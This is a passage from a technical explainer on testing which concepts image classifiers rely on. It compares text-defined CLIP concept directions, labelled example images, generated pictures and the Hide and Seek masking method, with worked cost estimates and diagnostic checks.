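The divergence is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of image sets, it correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy on Elements, and at more than 0.85 on bird photographs paired with Broden. In the bird test, the images with a concept came from one dataset and those without it from the other. The directions could therefore capture the difference between the datasets instead of the concept, which probably strengthened the correlation.

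Computing R² on the classifier's own images tests a map more directly, and it requires only running both models on those images, without labels. If R² is much lower there than on the images used to fit the map, the analyst should refit the map on the classifier's images.

A map can also miss features that CLIP doesn't encode. Suppose a class logit is 3z₁ + 4z₂, where the two features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. CLIP's vectors record z₁ but not z₂, which might be a faint mark left by one hospital's scanner. The map from CLIP can't produce a direction that includes z₂, and the map to CLIP gives z₂ a weight of 0. Every text-defined sensitivity then reflects only z₁, no matter how many concepts are tested.

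The analyst can detect this by predicting the logit from CLIP's image vectors. In the example, R² is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so a text explanation can't account for the other 64% of the logit's variance. A low R² means that the ranking leaves out most of what the classifier uses, but the analyst can't tell from R² what that is.

### Separating the map from the model

Nicolson and colleagues ranked sentences for chest X-rays, and one of the top five for "no finding" described a fractured wire in the breastbone. They leave it to future work to find out whether such results come mainly from the classifier, the map or noisy gradients.

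About 30 images with the concept and 30 without it can help to separate the first two causes. The analyst computes the class's sensitivity along three vectors:

1. the text vector, with the mean text vector subtracted, after multiplying it by the map's matrix
2. the difference between the mean CLIP image vectors of the two groups, after multiplying it by the same matrix
3. the difference between the mean features of the two groups in the target model

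The third sensitivity is computed without CLIP or the map. With a linear head, it is the average logit of the images with the concept minus the average logit of those without it. The vectors have different lengths, so the analyst should scale each to length 1 before comparing the sensitivities. Repeating the second and third calculations with random splits of the images shows how large a sensitivity can be by chance.

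| Text vector, mapped | Image difference, mapped | Difference in the target model | Likely source of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | High | The classifier |
| High | High | Near zero | The map |
| High | Near zero | Near zero | The text vector, or how the map treats text |

Suppose X-rays with a fractured breastbone wire get lower logits for "no finding" than X-rays without one. Then the classifier doesn't associate the wire with healthy patients, and the sentence's high rank is an error. If the mapped difference between the image vectors is also negative, the map handles images correctly and the problem is on the text side, so rewording the sentence would be a sensible next step.

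If all three sensitivities are high, the class score rises with the concept, but the classifier may be responding to something that accompanies it. Adding the concept to images and measuring the change in the logit can show whether the classifier responds to the concept itself, as in the purple ink experiment from the work on visual concept ranking.

At the last layer, the gradient consists of the class's weights, so any noise must come from how training happened to set them. To test for this noise, the analyst can keep the encoder and the map fixed, retrain the last layer on several random resamples of the training data, and recompute the ranking each time. This takes little compute because every run can reuse the same features. If a sentence ranks near the top in some runs and far down in others, its rank isn't evidence about the data or the concept. A stable rank rules out noise in the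 last layer only, since retraining the whole network could still change the features.

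## What text saves and when to use images instead

Defining concept directions from text removes the need for labelled images to define each concept. This saves a lot of labelling for a list of thousands of concepts, but very little for a single concept. Text-defined directions still need labelled images for checking, as example-based directions do.

### A budget for 5,000 concepts

Suppose an analyst wants to test 5,000 concepts, the number of report sentences that Nicolson and colleagues ranked for their X-ray classifier. Finding the directions from example images would take 100,000 labels, at the 20 labelled images per concept that Huang and colleagues used in their comparison. At ten seconds per label, that is about 280 hours of work. Finding the directions from text requires no concept labels at this stage. The analyst fits a map once on unlabelled images, then runs the text encoder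 once for each concept.

To check the directions, the analyst could label 60 images for each of 50 randomly chosen concepts.

| Cost | Example-based directions | Text-defined directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels to define 5,000 concepts | 100,000 | 0 |
| Labels to check 50 of them | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Unlabelled images to fit a map | 0 | About 256,000 (a fifth of ImageNet's training set) |
| One more concept | 20 labels | One pass through the text encoder |
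| One more target model | No new labels | A new map |

The figure of 100,000 is probably too high for everyday concepts. *Concept activation vectors* points out that images without a concept are usually easy to obtain, which would cut the number to about 50,000. Public collections already cover many common concepts. Broden, for example, has 63,305 images for 1,197 visual concepts. A team that explains ten classifiers in the same field can use the same labelled images for all of them.

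The budget is too low for rare concepts. If one X-ray in 100 shows a pacemaker, someone has to look through about 1,000 X-rays to find ten examples.

The check on 50 concepts estimates the share of reliable directions in the whole list. If 40 of the 50 pass, the true pass rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Around 1,000 of the 5,000 directions would then be unreliable, and the analyst wouldn't know which, so every concept in the final explanation needs its own check. Checking ten concepts would take another 600 labels, still far fewer than 100,000.

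### What the text route still needs

The vision-language model has to recognise the field's concepts in images. For X-rays, Nicolson and colleagues used BiomedCLIP instead of CLIP. An analyst can test whether a model recognises a concept before fitting a map to the target model, by scoring a few dozen labelled images with the vision-language model alone. If its AUROC for "collapsed lung" is close to 0.5, the map won't fix the problem.

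A larger CLIP model isn't necessarily better. Huang and colleagues trained directions with four versions of CLIP, and concept accuracy on a ResNet-18 ranged only from 76.1% to 78.2%. The best result came from B/32, which is much smaller than the L/14 version they used in their main experiments.

The map also needs images like those the classifier normally processes. Nicolson and colleagues had the X-rays they used to train their classifier, but an outside auditor may not have such images. The auditor also needs the target model's features and the weights of its final layer, which companies rarely provide for a model that customers can only query over the internet.

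### Generating the example images

An analyst can also use text to generate example images instead of collecting labelled ones. The analyst prompts an image generator with "striped", runs the resulting pictures through the target model and computes an ordinary example-based direction. This method doesn't need the map, and the analyst can look at the pictures to check that they show the intended concept.

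*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* reports the time and money needed to generate 200 pictures for each of 41 concepts. With two openly available generators, each set of 200 took 5 to 10 minutes on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, 5,000 concepts would take 17 to 35 days. A commercial generator cost about $150 for its share of the work, which included editing photographs to remove concepts.

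Directions computed from generated pictures were only moderately similar to those computed from real photographs. Generated pictures of a concept also varied less than photographs, so a direction computed from them can look stable while missing much of the concept's variety. When the researchers removed a concept from photographs of a class, its importance score fell by 0.031 on average with directions from real images, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 with directions from generated ones. Generated pictures are a reasonable second check on a few concepts, but they don't replace photographs.

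### Hiding the concept in the image

Hide and Seek, the method of Tokas and colleagues, needs neither concept labels nor access to the target model's features. It hides the concept in images and measures how the model's output changes. To find out whether a classifier uses smiles to predict "male", it takes these steps:

1. SigLIP encodes "a photo of a person smiling", and the method corrects the text vector by subtracting the mean text vector and orthogonalising.
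2. From an unlabelled collection of faces, the method takes the 50 images most similar to the text vector.
3. It divides each image into patches and selects those whose similarity to the text vector is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. These are about 7% of the patches and should cover the mouth.
4. It fills the selected patches in up to seven ways, such as blurring them or painting them black. It keeps the version for which the change in SigLIP's image vector best matches the text vector.
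5. It runs the original image x and the masked image x̃ through the classifier and compares the probabilities of "male".

The score for one image is

A(x) = M(x) − M(x̃)

where M is the probability of the class. The overall score for the concept is the mean of A over the 50 images divided by its standard deviation. This penalises concepts with noisy results, but it can also change the ranking. A concept that raises the probability by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, scores 2. One that raises it by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40, scores only 0.5. A concept that matters a lot in some images and not at all in others can therefore rank below one with a small, steady effect.

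Because the method uses only outputs, it also works for models that don't classify images. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten captioning models and measured how much more probability each gave to words like "he" than to words like "she". Hiding a tie made the captions less male for nine of the ten models, and hiding a cake made them less female for seven.

Running the method on a second model takes little extra time. On an A100 graphics card, the method took 238 seconds for two face classification tasks, and only 6 of those seconds were spent on the classifier itself. TCAV, the standard example-based method, took 350 seconds and would have to repeat all of that work for another classifier. Text-defined directions are also much faster than Hide and Seek for long lists of concepts. With 5,000 concepts, Hide and Seek would have to encode up to 5,000 × 50 × 7 = 1.75 million masked images,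 whereas the directions need one matrix product once the map is in place.

Hide and Seek can't handle concepts that have no location in the image, such as lighting or happiness. A mask may also hide more than the concept. Covering the mouth removes lipstick along with the smile, so the score for "smiling" may partly reflect the lipstick.

### How well the masking scores hold up

To evaluate the method, Tokas and colleagues needed reference scores for how much each classifier depends on each concept. For faces, they took existing outlines of 26 attributes, painted the outlined regions black and averaged the change in class probability over 100 images. COCO-Stuff has no outlines for the 103 concepts they tested, so they used a detector and a segmentation model to create them.

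They then correlated each method's ranking with the ranking from the reference scores. Besides TCAV, they tested three concept bottlenecks that imitate the classifier's predictions and use their own final weights as concept scores. The table shows the best of the three in each case.

| Dataset | Classifier | Hide and Seek | TCAV | Best bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
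| CelebA | ViT | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| COCO-Stuff | ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.168 |
| COCO-Stuff | ViT | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| COCO-Stuff | ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek came first in all six cases, though its correlations on COCO-Stuff were low. The comparison on faces is fairer because TCAV's example images also came from CelebA. For COCO-Stuff, they came from Broden, and a mismatch between image collections can degrade example-based directions.

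Hide and Seek also kept its lead on faces when its images came from other collections. With a ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.571 with one collection and 0.463 with another, whose tight crops often leave out hats and necklaces. But the face test has only 26 concepts per class, so a single correlation could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2.

The reference scores may favor Hide and Seek because they come from nearly the same procedure. Both cover part of an image and record the change in probability. If a black patch in the middle of a face confuses a classifier regardless of what it covers, the effect will appear in both sets of scores as reliance on the concept. TCAV measures the effect of a small change in the features, so it could measure that effect correctly and still disagree with the reference scores.

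Tokas and colleagues reply with an experiment whose reference doesn't involve masking. They added a block, coloured by class, to some of the training images and trained a classifier at each of 11 rates from 0% to 100%. At higher rates, the classifier can rely more on the block and less on real concepts, so its accuracy on images without the block falls. Scores for real concepts should shrink too. The average size of Hide and Seek's scores had a correlation with this accuracy of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and neither was statistically significant.

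This answers only part of the objection. The experiment tests whether the scores shrink overall, but not whether they rank the concepts correctly, which is what the table is about. It also favours masking, since the output of a classifier that has stopped using faces will hardly change when part of a face is masked. Tokas and colleagues didn't test TextCAVs or LG-CAV, so their results don't show whether masking is more accurate than a text-defined direction in the target model.

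### Choosing between text and images

Text is the better choice for a broad search. The analyst can accept some bad directions because the ranking is only used to choose what to investigate. The human work is also modest. For the X-ray classifier, it meant reading 250 of 25,000 sentence-class pairs.

The same text vectors can reveal changes in the data. Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a set of photographs, taken in people's homes, that ImageNet classifiers often misclassify. Scores for "indoors" were clearly higher on ObjectNet. A company could track a few hundred such scores for the images its classifier receives and look into any that shift.

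Labelled images are the better choice for checking a single high-stakes claim. If a hospital wants to know whether its classifier relies on chest tubes, text saves perhaps 20 labels, a small saving compared with the harm a wrong answer could do. The images should come from the hospital's own data. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments on synthetic pictures, example-based directions had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the true ones when the labelled images came from the task itself, and 0.47 when they came from abstract patterns.

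The labels also need checking, even in an established dataset. Tokas and colleagues found wrong labels for 27 of the 170 concepts in a widely used version of Broden, including "eye", "mouth" and "clock", and dropped those concepts.

Masking the tubes or editing them out of the images also helps test the claim. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* reports that when concepts were edited out of photographs, larger drops in a concept's importance tended to go with larger drops in the class probability (a rank correlation of 0.66). If a direction and an edit give conflicting results about the tubes, the hospital shouldn't make the claim yet.

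In a specialist field, the choice between text and images depends on whether a suitable vision-language model exists. If one passes the test on a few dozen labelled images, text is worth using for the search, and experts can label images only for the concepts that matter. If none does, expert labels are safer, and a short list of well-chosen concepts is more useful than thousands of unreliable ones.

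Some concepts are hard to put into words, such as a texture that a pathologist recognises but has no name for. In these cases, the analyst should collect example images and compute the direction from them. A language model may then be able to suggest a name. Moayeri and colleagues mapped the class weights of three ImageNet classifiers into CLIP's space and had a language model turn each into a single word. People judged the word relevant for 92% to 95% of the classes. Object classes usually have common names, though, so an unnamed texture would be much harder.

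When a few labelled images are available, it makes sense to use them together with text, as LG-CAV does by adding a classification loss on the labelled images to the loss on CLIP's scores. Huang and colleagues found that the directions improved as the weight on CLIP's scores rose to about three times the weight on the labels, and got worse beyond that. The best ratio probably depends on the number of labels and on how accurately the vision-language model scores images for the concept.

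Text can also make examples faster to find. If half of the X-rays that score highest for "pacemaker" show one, a radiologist needs to look at about 20 to find ten, instead of about 1,000. These will tend to be pacemakers that the vision-language model recognises easily, so the images for the final check should come from a random sample or from existing patient records.
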